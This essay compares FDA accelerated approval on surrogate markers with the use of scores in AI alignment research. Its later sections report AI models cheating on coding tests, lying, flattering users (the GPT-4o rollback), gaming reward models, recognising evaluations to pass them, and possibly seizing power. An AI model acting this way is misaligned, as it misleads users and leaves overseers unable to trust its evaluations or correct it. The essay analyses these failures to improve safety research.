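Conversion to ordinary approval is a poor test, because the FDA often bases it on another surrogate result. The table combines the study by Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff with two others. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) studied cancer drugs that older Americans received through Medicare, the public insurance programme. AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate End Points in FDA Accelerated Approvals* (2025) covers drugs and vaccines for diseases other than cancer.

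| Accelerated approvals | Converted to ordinary approval | Converted on a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, 2013–2017 | 48 | 29 (60%) |
| Cancer, 2012–2020 | 51 | 26 (51%) |
| Other diseases, 2013–2024 | 19 | 10 (53%) |

In seven of the 19 non-cancer conversions, the confirmatory trial used the same endpoint as the original trial. When that endpoint is a surrogate, the second trial can confirm that the drug affects the marker, but it doesn't test whether the marker predicts how patients fare. After conversion, the company has little reason to run another trial that might produce unfavorable results. Among the 26 surrogate-based conversions that Naci and colleagues found, 15 drugs had shown no survival benefit, and the effect of the other 11 on survival was unknown.

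### Late trials

By the end of 2021 the FDA had granted 278 accelerated approvals, and 104 of them still had unfinished confirmatory trials in May 2022. HHS OIG found that 35 of the 104 (34 percent) had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four were five to nearly twelve years late. The other 69 weren't due yet, so 34 percent understates how often trials run late. A separate study that HCPLive summarised found that most confirmatory studies missed their agreed deadlines.

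Companies sometimes have good reasons for delays in confirmatory trials. The best existing treatment can change during a trial, which makes the original comparison obsolete. Early approval also slows trials, because patients who can get a drug from their doctor have less reason to accept a 50 percent chance of a placebo. Pralatrexate (Folotyn), a lymphoma drug, received accelerated approval in 2009 with no confirmatory trial under way. Doctors adopted it, enrolment became harder, and a new owner took over the drug in 2019. The current trial should finish in 2030, 21 years after approval.

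Companies that expect a good trial result want it quickly, but those that expect a bad one have an incentive to delay, because they earn money from the drug until the trial ends. The inspector general estimated that Medicare and Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on drugs with overdue trials. In the study that Healio describes, drugs with the FDA's strongest safety warning also took longer to convert to full approval. So the longer a trial is overdue, the more doubtful doctors should be about the drug.

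Recent figures overstate how quickly cancer drugs convert from accelerated to regular approval. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the average time to conversion fell from 4.3 years for 1992–2013 to 2.3 years for 2014–2024. But a drug approved in 2022 can only appear in the second average if it converted within two years, so the average omits recent drugs that are taking longer. Becker's Hospital Review's *Only 43% of fast-tracked cancer drugs show benefits* reports that the time to regular approval rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years for drugs approved between 2013 and 2017, which have had longer to convert.

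### Withdrawals

For most of the pathway's history, the FDA rarely removed a drug when the company had failed to confirm its benefit. It withdrew six cancer approvals between 1999 and 2021 and 25 more after that, usually by asking the company to give up the approval voluntarily. By the end of 2021, about 13 percent of accelerated approvals had been withdrawn, and half of those withdrawals happened that year.

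Three companies have fought the withdrawal of an accelerated approval. Genentech delayed the withdrawal of bevacizumab for breast cancer by 11 months, and the makers of Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, delayed its withdrawal by 30 months. The third dispute, over the myeloma drug melphalan flufenamide (Pepaxto), took seven months under faster procedures that Congress created in 2022.

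Doctors don't always wait for the FDA to withdraw an approval before they cut back on a drug. Craven (2025), in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval*, describes four cancer uses for which drugs failed their confirmatory trials. The failures became public 12 to 113 months after approval, and formal withdrawal took another 1 to 47 months. Doctors used the drugs less after the failures became public, but didn't stop completely.

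Some withdrawals come after patients have been harmed. The FDA approved voxelotor (Oxbryta) for sickle cell disease in 2019 because it raised haemoglobin. Later data linked it to more deaths and more of the painful crises the disease causes, and Pfizer withdrew it in 2024.

### Bevacizumab, Makena, aducanumab and Elevidys

Bevacizumab (Avastin) slows the growth of blood vessels that feed tumours. In the trial behind its 2008 approval for breast cancer, 722 women took the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel with or without it. Median progression-free survival was 11.8 months with bevacizumab and 5.9 without. Median overall survival was 26.7 and 25.2 months, a difference that chance could explain. Two large placebo-controlled trials later found gains in progression-free survival of roughly one to three months, so Kaltenboeck and colleagues are too harsh when they write that the later trials showed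 no gain. But no trial showed longer overall survival, and the drug caused serious side effects, some of them fatal. The FDA withdrew the breast cancer approval in November 2011. European regulators looked at much the same evidence and kept the approval for its use with paclitaxel.

People often cite this as a case where the pathway worked properly, and it mostly did, because the confirmatory trials finished within about three years and the FDA acted on the results.

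In February 2011, the FDA approved Makena, a synthetic hormone for women who have already had a premature baby. It relied on birth before 37 weeks as a surrogate for illness and death in newborns. In a trial of 463 women, 36 percent of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55 percent on placebo. The results of the confirmatory trial, in 1,708 women, came out in 2019. Births before 35 weeks were about equally common on the drug and on placebo, at 11.0 and 11.5 percent, and so was serious illness or death among the babies, at 5.6 and 5.0 percent.

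The surrogate may have been sound in this case, but the drug's effect on it was not replicated. The 55 percent rate in the first trial's placebo group was unusually high, which may have made the drug look better than it was. The second trial had a different problem, because the drug was already in use in America and three quarters of the women came from other countries, where their risk was lower. The manufacturer cited this lower risk to argue for more time, and Makena stayed on sale until April 2023.

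Aducanumab (Aduhelm) removes amyloid plaques from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen tested it in two identical trials with about 1,600 patients each. In both, the high dose removed a large share of the plaque. Patients on that dose declined 22 percent more slowly than those on placebo in one trial, but 2 percent faster in the other. About a third of patients on the high dose had swelling in the brain, usually without symptoms. The FDA's advisers voted against approval, and the agency's statisticians found no association between plaque removal and clinical outcomes in the trials.

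The FDA then switched to accelerated approval in June 2021, on the grounds that removing plaque was reasonably likely to help. A surrogate normally stands in for clinical results that don't exist yet, but the FDA already had results from two large trials and relied on the surrogate because those results conflicted. Three advisers resigned, and Medicare decided to pay for the drug only within approved clinical studies. Biogen abandoned the drug, and the approval ended in November 2024.

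Amyloid may still be a useful surrogate for some drugs. Lecanemab, a similar antibody, won accelerated approval in January 2023. It won ordinary approval that July, after a trial in 1,795 patients found that it slowed decline by 27 percent. But Kaltenboeck and colleagues count eight plaque-clearing antibodies that reached large trials, and only two showed any sign of slowing the disease.

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, also from Sarepta, that costs $3.2 million per patient. It gives muscle cells a gene for a shortened form of dystrophin. The surrogate was the amount of this shortened protein in the muscles, which shows that the gene works but is only weak evidence of whether the protein works. The FDA approved Elevidys in June 2023 for boys aged four and five who could still walk. In the confirmatory trial, EMBARK, boys on the therapy improved by 2.6 points on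 a 34-point scale of motor function and those on placebo by 1.9, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The FDA nevertheless converted the approval for boys who could walk. It pointed to secondary results, such as the time boys took to get up from the floor, which parents said mattered to them. It also extended accelerated approval to patients who could no longer walk. Several patients later died of acute liver failure. In July 2025 the FDA demanded that Sarepta stop all shipments, then let treatment resume for boys who could walk. Unlike a pill, a gene therapy can't be stopped once it has been given, so a withdrawal would have come too late for the nearly 1,000 people who had received Elevidys.

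### How sure should a regulator be?

Suppose a working drug saves 20 lives per 1,000 patients and a harmful one costs 50. (The second figure is close to the excess in CAST, 48 deaths per 1,000.) If the drug works with probability *p* and is harmful otherwise, early approval saves lives on average when:

20*p* > 50(1 − *p*), so *p* > 50/70, or about 71 percent

That is a demanding standard, since only 43 percent of the 46 cancer approvals that Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff followed had a confirmed benefit. But most drugs that fail aren't nearly as dangerous as flecainide. If a failed drug does nothing, the 50 becomes zero, and any chance of success justifies early approval if we count only lives. If it leads to 5 extra deaths per 1,000, perhaps because patients give up a slightly better treatment to take it, the threshold is 5/25, or 20 percent.

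Time matters too. Let *B* be the lives a working drug saves per 1,000 patients and *H* the lives a harmful one costs. Early approval brings a working drug forward by *t* years, and a harmful drug stays on the market for *w* years. If the same number of patients start treatment each year, the threshold is:

*p* = *Hw* / (*Bt* + *Hw*)

With *t* fixed at three years:

| If the drug fails, it ... | Chance of success needed |
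|---|---|
| costs 50 lives per 1,000 and stays for 9 years | 88% |
| costs 50 lives per 1,000 and stays for 3 years | 71% |
| costs 50 lives per 1,000 and stays for 1 year | 45% |
| costs 5 lives per 1,000 and stays for 3 years | 20% |
| does nothing | 0% |

A fast confirmatory trial therefore makes it reasonable for a regulator to approve a drug with a 50 percent chance of working, which would be reckless if a harmful drug might stay on sale for nine years.

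Real drugs can help or harm patients, and many do neither. Naci and colleagues examined 90 cancer uses with accelerated approval. The drug had a proven survival benefit in 27 of them, and the model estimated a loss of life in 4. Suppose the 27 each saved 20 lives per 1,000 patients, the 4 each lost 50, and the rest had no effect. The average across all 90 would be 6.0 lives saved and 2.2 lost per 1,000, a net gain of 3.8, even though fewer than a third of the drugs clearly worked. But the survival effect was unknown for 33 of the 90 uses. If seven of those were equally harmful and none were helpful, the gain would disappear.

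This arithmetic leaves out money, side effects short of death, and the disappointment of patients who spend their last months on a drug that does nothing, all of which raise the threshold. It also requires the regulator to know roughly how bad a failure could be, which is rarely clear from a small marker trial.

### What speed is worth

The most favourable estimate comes from a model of 69 cancer treatments approved between 2006 and 2022. *The Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs* recounts that, in this model, the pathway added about 263,000 life-years for roughly 911,000 American patients, with a range of 148,000 to 368,000 under different assumptions. Johnson & Johnson presents the same study on its policy research site as *Life years gained from the FDA accelerated approval program in oncology*, so the source has an interest in the result.

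Naci and colleagues are much more critical of the pathway, but they calculated that early access gave 178,708 Medicare patients 76,164 more years of life between 2012 and 2022. That is about five months per patient, compared with three and a half months in the more favourable study. The comparison is rough because the populations and periods differ, but both sides seem to agree that the pathway has added many years of life.

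In the Medicare study, three approvals for melanoma and lung cancer accounted for 68 percent of the life-years gained. Only 45 percent of patients received a drug for a use with a proven survival benefit, while 48 percent received one for a use with no such benefit. Seventeen percent of all patients, some of them already counted in these groups, took drugs for uses that the FDA or the company later withdrew. Early access cost Medicare about $20.1 billion more than standard care would have.

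Critics could reply that the FDA should have approved only the three winners early. Nobody could have identified them with certainty, but the FDA had some clues. Company executives, insurers and others interviewed by Kaltenboeck and colleagues thought a large effect on the surrogate was a good predictor of success. The FDA could demand larger effects and would probably lose few of the drugs that matter most.

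Both estimates probably overstate the time saved, because they count from accelerated approval to actual conversion. Without early sales, companies would have had a strong reason to finish their trials sooner. Results for single cancers depend heavily on the method. *Clinical Benefits of the Accelerated Approval Program in Oncology*, a conference abstract, credits the pathway with nearly 160,000 life-years for 233,305 breast cancer patients, or about eight months each. The costs in the Medicare study imply only about 1,600 life-years for 31,245 breast cancer patients, less than three weeks each. Different drugs and age groups can hardly explain a gap that wide, so at least one set of assumptions must be badly wrong.

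Another argument for surrogates is that, without them, some drugs never get developed. Companies usually file patents early, so each extra year of trials means one less year of protected sales. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) compared blood cancers, where the FDA relied on surrogates in 92 percent of approvals, with solid tumours, where it did so in 53 percent. The Institute for Progress reports that blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research investment, and that each year cut from the time to market raised investment by an estimated 7 to 23 percent. Budish and colleagues estimate that the missing research led to the loss of about 890,000 life-years among Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003.

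That figure is several times larger than any estimate of the benefit from early access, but it is also much less certain. Blood cancers differ from solid tumours in other ways, such as being easier to research because doctors can sample them with a needle. The argument also works only if the surrogate is good. Companies will invest in whatever earns approval, so if a poor marker earns it, they will spend the extra money on drugs that change that marker. The study is therefore better evidence for paying to validate surrogates than for accepting weak ones.

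### The 2022 reform and after

After the dispute over aducanumab, Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act in December 2022, which lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must report the trial's progress every 180 days instead of once a year, and the agency can withdraw approvals through a faster procedure. A new council inside the FDA oversees the pathway.

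By 2025 the agency had explained how it would use these powers. A trial counts as under way if it has a realistic completion date, has enrolled its first patients and is making enough progress to finish on time. Drug labels must describe the uncertainty about clinical benefit. For cancer drugs, the FDA prefers randomised trials to single-arm ones. It encourages companies to use one randomised trial both to get accelerated approval and to confirm the benefit, with an early analysis of the surrogate and a later one of survival. Using one trial is probably the most useful of these ideas, because patients enrol before the drug goes on sale.

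These rules mainly address the third and fourth premises, and the FDA has already made exceptions to them. In September 2025 it gave accelerated approval to elamipretide (Forzinity) for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease with fewer than 150 living American patients, based on patients' knee muscle strength. Enrolment in the confirmatory trial was not due to start until early 2026. Requiring enrolment to start before approval might have prevented both the approval and the trial, because there were so few patients and the small company developing the drug had already laid off 30 percent of its staff.

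In February 2026, FDA commissioner Marty Makary and a senior deputy, Vinay Prasad, announced in a medical journal that the agency would by default require one main trial for a new drug instead of two. The health department confirmed that this could apply to accelerated approval too (BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*). Analysts expected exceptions for trials with short-term surrogates (BioSpace's *It’s Official* (2026)). The change was modest in practice, since about 60 percent of new types of drug in the previous five years had already been approved on a single study (The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026)).

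Both officials had left their posts by the summer. The FDA's revised draft guidance allows one trial plus confirmatory evidence, as the law has since 1997, but doesn't explicitly make one trial the default, according to Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026). In November 2026 the agency was phasing out a voucher programme that had promised some companies very fast reviews, according to The Cancer Letter's *FDA shelves Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher program* (2026). The programme sped up the FDA's review without reducing the time companies spent collecting evidence.

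The FDA still grants accelerated approval, as it did in September 2026 for sevabertinib, a lung cancer drug for patients with a particular mutation (The Cancer Letter's *FDA grants accelerated approval to sevabertinib* (2026)). Kaltenboeck and colleagues want the agency to go further by consulting outside advisers on these approvals and scoring the quality of each company's evidence to spot trials likely to fail. The National Pharmaceutical Council, whose members include large drug companies, replied that the pathway "is largely working as intended" (Newsmax's *Report Calls for More Scrutiny in FDA Drug Approvals* (2026)).

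The larger gap may lie outside the accelerated pathway. Al-Faruque describes a study of 385 cancer approvals by Shkabari and colleagues, in which most of the recent approvals based on surrogates were ordinary ones, without the pathway's requirement for a confirmatory trial. The researchers consider approving drugs this way worse than accelerated approval because it removes the "safety net". If the reform makes the accelerated route more demanding, companies will have one more reason to seek ordinary approval based on the same surrogate.

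## The argument from fast feedback in alignment research

Accelerated approval gets a drug to patients years early, and a confirmatory trial is supposed to show later whether the surrogate correctly predicted the drug's benefit. Many AI alignment researchers hope to find their mistakes much sooner. They can try a training method, score the result and move on to another within days.

### What an alignment metric measures

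Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train a model on a huge collection of text, then adjust it to be helpful and honest and to refuse dangerous requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. A model is aligned to the extent that it behaves as its developers and users intend. Developers don't program this behaviour line by line, so they have to test the model to find out how it behaves.

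An alignment metric turns the result of such a test into a score. For instance, researchers can give a model coding tasks that have no honest solution and count how often it tries to cheat. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites a rate of 45 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Other metrics measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, or how often it tells users what they want to hear (sycophancy).

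In the comparison with medicine, the training method is the drug and the evaluation score is the marker. The outcome that matters, the clinical endpoint, is how the model behaves in real use and how later, more capable models behave when developers train them the same way. An off-target effect would be a change in behaviour that the evaluation doesn't cover. For example, training that stops a model from cheating on coding tasks might make it more willing to mislead users about other work.

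It is less clear what corresponds to the patient. The model receives the treatment, but a failed treatment mostly harms users and bystanders. The statistical methods are easier to transfer. To validate a metric, researchers would need many training methods, each with a known effect on both the score and later behaviour. Each method would be one data point, as each drug trial is. Knowing only that models with better scores tend to behave better would be weaker evidence, equivalent to an association across patients.

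### The case for testing quickly

Anthropic, which develops Claude, argues in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that scientists rarely make rapid progress "without close contact with our object of study", and that they usually need some "ground truth" to test their ideas against. In AI safety, it says, this comes mainly from training and evaluating models. It thinks researchers who rely on theory alone could easily spend years on problems that never arise and miss the ones that do.

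Anthropic also argues that safety researchers need the most capable models, because some dangers may appear only in systems near human ability and some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells such models, but the claim could still be right.

The philosopher Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people check it. In some fields, researchers only need to check whether a number improved. In ordinary sciences such as biology, they run experiments, argue about what the results mean, and usually agree in the end. In philosophy and futurism, they mostly have to think and argue. Carlsmith puts much of alignment research with the ordinary sciences. He thinks it has an advantage over biology, because researchers have full access to a model's behaviour and internal workings and can run experiments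 "at computer-speeds". He warns that the experiments could become expensive if each one required repeating a model's initial training.

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2023 that the field had an approach "we can actually iterate on". He also argued that checking work is often easier than producing it. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he writes that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". He lists failures in earlier models, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheating on test cases and OpenAI's o3 lying, which researchers could see and therefore work on.

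Scores that arrive quickly also have to track the behaviour that matters, and keep tracking it as models become more capable. The medical cases give reason to doubt both, even though the tests themselves were accurate. Heart monitors counted extra beats correctly, but the drugs that suppressed those beats caused more deaths. Blood tests measured cholesterol correctly, but LDL cholesterol predicted the benefit of statins and not the harm from torcetrapib, so a relationship that holds for one treatment may not carry over to a new one. Like those trials, an experiment on a model provides ground truth only about what it measured, the model's behaviour in that experiment.

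### Speed against validity

Imagine that researchers score *n* candidate training methods and keep the one with the best score. Each method has a score *S* and a true value *V*, which is how much it would improve the behaviour that matters. Put both on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and assume that they follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve) with correlation *r* across methods. Then:

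*V* = *rS* + √(1 − *r*²) × *e*

The last term, *e*, is everything about the true value that the score doesn't reflect. It is independent of *S*, so choosing the best score leaves it at zero on average. The expected true gain is therefore:

E(*V*) = *r* × E(highest of *n* scores)

On average, the highest of 10 scores is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the highest of 100 is 2.51, and the highest of 1,000 is 3.24. The table gives the expected true gain, in standard deviations.

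| Methods tested | *r* = 0.9 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.38 | 0.77 | 0.15 | −0.31 |
| 100 | 2.26 | 1.25 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| 1,000 | 2.92 | 1.62 | 0.32 | −0.65 |

Testing 1,000 methods with a weak metric (*r* = 0.1) gains 0.32 standard deviations, while testing 10 with a good one (*r* = 0.9) gains about 1.4. Increasing the number of methods from 10 to 1,000 only about doubles the gain, and so does doubling *r*. Researchers with the weak metric would have to test around 10⁴³ methods to match the good one in a single round. If *r* is negative, testing more methods does more harm.

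Looking at a single round understates the value of speed, though, because researchers can build on each winner. Suppose they test ten new variants of the last winner in every round, with the same spread and the same *r*. The gains then add up, and nine rounds with *r* = 0.1 match one round with *r* = 0.9. If a weak test takes a week and a good one takes three years, the weak test achieves the same gain in nine weeks.

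This is probably the best argument for fast feedback, but it assumes that *r* stays the same. Over those nine rounds the score would rise by nearly 14 standard deviations, far beyond the range where anyone had observed how it relates to behaviour. The correlation could shrink or turn negative, as in the extremal form of Goodhart's law. Researchers couldn't detect this from the scores alone, because the winning score rises by 1.54 standard deviations a round whether *r* is 0.1 or −0.1.

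To test a metric, researchers would have to compare methods' scores with their real outcomes. They would need outcomes for about 780 methods to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a correlation of 0.1 from zero at the usual 5 percent significance level, but only about seven for a correlation of 0.9. So researchers can recognise a very good metric from a few methods, but they would struggle to tell a weak one from a useless one.

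Adding more tests for each method helps if the tests have different flaws. Suppose each score has a correlation of 0.5 with the true value. The average of ten such scores has a correlation of 0.88 if their errors are independent, but only 0.61 if the errors of any two scores have a correlation of 0.5. Even a thousand scores with errors correlated this way would reach only 0.63. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared errors to be common, because researchers rely on the same assumptions and methods. They expect the problem to get worse when AI systems do the research, since many of them will be copies of one model.

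### Why sceptics distrust the scores

Choosing methods by their scores can hide problems instead of fixing them. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022), a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers remove the messages, and the software fails silently. Wentworth thinks RLHF has the same effect, because it rewards whatever looks good to the people rating the answers, including mistakes they overlook. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. Flecainide likewise removed the extra heartbeats that doctors could see without making patients safer.

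A capable model might also conceal its behaviour on purpose. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (Karnofsky, 2022) compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean for years while running a sophisticated doping operation. If researchers change a model's training and then catch it deceiving people half as often, it may be deceiving people less, or it may have become better at deception or at judging when it would be caught.

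Researchers can also overlook a problem because they don't know to look for it. Adding lead to petrol made engines run more smoothly. Wentworth points out that engineers could not have seen the harm by testing the fuel in a laboratory, because it took decades of large-scale use to appear.

Most current safety tests check for known problems. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. It found that 81 percent covered only risks researchers had defined in advance, and 79 percent relied mainly on a pass or fail rate.

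Such a rate can mislead even when the risk is well known. Yu and colleagues report that Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 2.2 percent of self-harm prompts and 15.2 percent of sexual prompts in one benchmark, about a sevenfold difference. But in a collection of real conversations, sexual requests were about 120 times as common as self-harm requests. If these failure rates held in real use, the model would comply with roughly 800 times as many sexual requests as self-harm requests. Neither the sevenfold nor the 800-fold difference reflects how much damage each answer does.

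Even a metric that works today could fail once a model has more power. Soares (2023), in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, imagines making a man, Bob, the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would be a safe dictator of a country. While the townspeople can still beat him up or deny him the job, his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Soares also points to Newtonian mechanics, which made excellent predictions for centuries but would fail for a spacecraft close to the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as one in Mercury's orbit. He concludes that when an AI system could first really seize power, researchers will have to trust a new theory of how such systems think, and that scientific theories seldom work on the first try.

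In 2022 Karnofsky also worried that the available models were too simple to show the behaviour that matters, so that studying them was like studying human medicine using only mice. This objection is weaker now that models cheat and lie often enough for researchers to study this behaviour directly. It still applies to systems far more capable than people, which nobody can study yet.

He also contrasts AI safety with fields, including medicine, where he thinks early tests are a good guide. Researchers test a drug in the laboratory, then in animals, then in people, and he considers each stage reasonably predictive of the next. Torcetrapib looked promising until its large trial, which suggests that this view is too generous. Medicine's real advantage is that researchers can count deaths directly in the last stage. Doctors still misread the heart even though it can't deceive them, so there is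 reason to be careful with alignment metrics even if models never try to deceive.

### What the optimists reply

Carlsmith agrees that nobody can safely give a superintelligent AI a real chance to take over and watch what it does, though the experiment would be very informative. He replies that scientists often make good predictions about things they haven't observed. For example, he trusts Bob not to stab him with a butcher's knife, although he has never handed Bob one. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks tests on today's models are worthless. But people can trust Bob partly because they know how millions of other people behave around knives, and there is no such record for an AI system more capable than any before it.

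Perhaps developers can gather the evidence they need to validate a metric by moving in small steps. Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each generation of AI systems helps researchers gather evidence about a slightly more capable successor. At every step, researchers could check whether the scores had predicted the new model's behaviour. But errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps has an independent 95 percent chance of preserving the relationship between score and behaviour, the chance that all ten do is about 60 percent. Bowkis and colleagues also warn that a developer might deploy a dangerous model before anyone found the error in its safety assessment.

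*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a response to Wentworth, considers whether careful iteration could turn a model that accepts correction in familiar situations into one that accepts it everywhere. It still treats building a superintelligence this way as reckless.

A reader commenting on Soares's essay cites the Wright brothers as evidence for experiment over theory. The Wrights found that much of the published aerodynamics was wrong, collected their own data, and worked out how to steer once they had a capable glider to practise on. The example supports building and testing things, but the Wrights could observe the outcome they cared about, actual flight, so they didn't need a surrogate.

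Carlsmith also stresses the difference between training on a test and using it as a check. If developers train a model until a lie detector stops going off, they may only have taught the model to beat the detector. If they train it some other way and then use the detector once, a pass is better evidence. But each time they reject a model and try again, they select for a good score, as in the calculation with *n* candidates, so a held-back test loses some of its value with every reuse.

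Several of the optimists are careful about what current scores can establish. Anthropic says that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like the optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from an internal Anthropic document, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but still reaches the conclusion in its title. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Leike as saying that a solvable problem still takes work to solve.

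### How models differ from patients

Models are in some ways much better experimental subjects than people. A doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug, but AI researchers can copy a model, train one copy with a new method, leave the other alone and give both the same prompts. A drug trial shows only the net change in a marker, whereas comparing the two copies shows which prompts got better answers and which got worse ones. Researchers can also repeat the training with different random choices to check whether the result was a fluke.

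Alignment researchers can also intervene inside the model. Carlsmith describes research that traced how a model produced certain answers, then altered the relevant internal features to test the explanation. Medical researchers can rarely hold a marker fixed in this way. Alignment researchers can also train a known flaw into a model and see whether a test finds it, but doctors can't induce a fatal arrhythmia in patients to test a heart monitor.

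A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. A patient's blood pressure can also rise when a doctor measures it, but the rise isn't an attempt to pass the test. Blinding a drug trial only requires concealing who gets which treatment, whereas AI researchers would have to conceal that a test is happening, and small slips can reveal it. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI research assistant that puts "scheming test" in a file name that the model under test can read.

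Researchers also can't test the models they most want to know about, because those models don't exist yet. CAST, by contrast, could recruit people much like those already taking the drugs. Running a million copies of today's model gives a very precise estimate of how that model behaves, but no observations of its successors.

Some mistakes in alignment may also be harder to undo than mistakes in medicine. Doctors can take patients off a harmful drug, and developers can retrain or withdraw a model that flatters its users or cheats on coding tasks. But nobody could withdraw a system that had taken control away from people. Carlsmith notes that engineers can try again after a mistake ruins a training run, but might not get another chance after a mistake in the safety case for a dangerous system. In the earlier formula for approving a drug on a surrogate, the required chance of success rises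 towards 100 percent if nobody can ever remove a harmful product.

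## Cases where alignment scores and behaviour came apart

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that had done well in testing but flattered users so heavily that the company restored the old version within days. Researchers have found similar gaps between scores and behaviour in experiments. In some, behaviour got worse while the score improved, much as the drugs tested in CAST suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased deaths. In others, behaviour improved, but by less than the score suggested.

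### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, each rating answers on a quality such as correctness, safety or popularity with users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial on its own.

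OpenAI then tested the combined model. Its offline evaluations, sets of test questions used as a proxy for usefulness, generally looked good. People also seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers who chatted with the model said it "felt" slightly off, but they did not name flattery as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of its release tests measured it. The company decided to rely on the good test results despite the testers' unease.

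The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) attributes the withdrawal to complaints from users.

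Behaviour got worse, as outcomes did in CAST, but the cause looks more like torcetrapib's. The update pleased users, as intended, but also changed something that no test covered. OpenAI thinks the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and gives no rate of sycophancy for either version, so the size of the change is unclear.

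The A/B test was close to a randomised trial, but its endpoint was inadequate. Its measures included thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had trained the model to win. Some confirmatory drug trials have the same weakness because they measure the original surrogate again. Ratings also arrive quickly, so they would record that someone enjoyed being agreed with today but miss the regret that person might feel about a decision a month later. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

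OpenAI caught the problem within days because users noticed the flattery and complained. Doctors who prescribed flecainide couldn't easily tell that it was killing patients, since sudden death was already common among the people they treated. If the update had instead made the model worse at questions whose answers users can't check, they might never have complained.

OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its release tests and promised to block a launch over bad behaviour even when the A/B results are good. The new test should catch sycophancy if it recurs. But OpenAI would again depend on testers who feel that something is off, and on its own willingness to listen to them, to catch a side effect that nobody has thought to measure.

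### Optimising against a stand-in for people

OpenAI researchers had studied a simpler version of this problem in 2022. In RLHF, asking people to judge every answer would cost too much, so developers train a separate program, called a reward model, on people's choices between pairs of answers. They then train the chatbot to get high scores from the reward model.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the same expense by using a large "gold" reward model instead of human judges to measure the outcome. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, using that model's rating as the score and the gold model's rating as the outcome.

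They optimised with reinforcement learning, which changes the language model, and with best-of-*n*, which does not. Best-of-*n* generates *n* answers to each question and keeps the one that the small reward model rates highest. With both methods, the small model's rating kept rising, while the gold rating rose at first and then fell.

Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised answers have moved from the original model's. With the gold rating *R* starting at 0, the results fitted two formulas:

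Best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The gold judge's rating rises faster when α is larger and starts to fall earlier when β is larger. For best-of-*n*, the rating peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. With further optimisation, the gold judge rates the model below the original.

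Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per question, then tested it on up to 60,000, and it predicted the new results well. That is a better test than fitting a curve afterwards. But it extrapolates less than it seems to, because generating sixty times as many answers only raises *d* from about 2.4 to 3.2.

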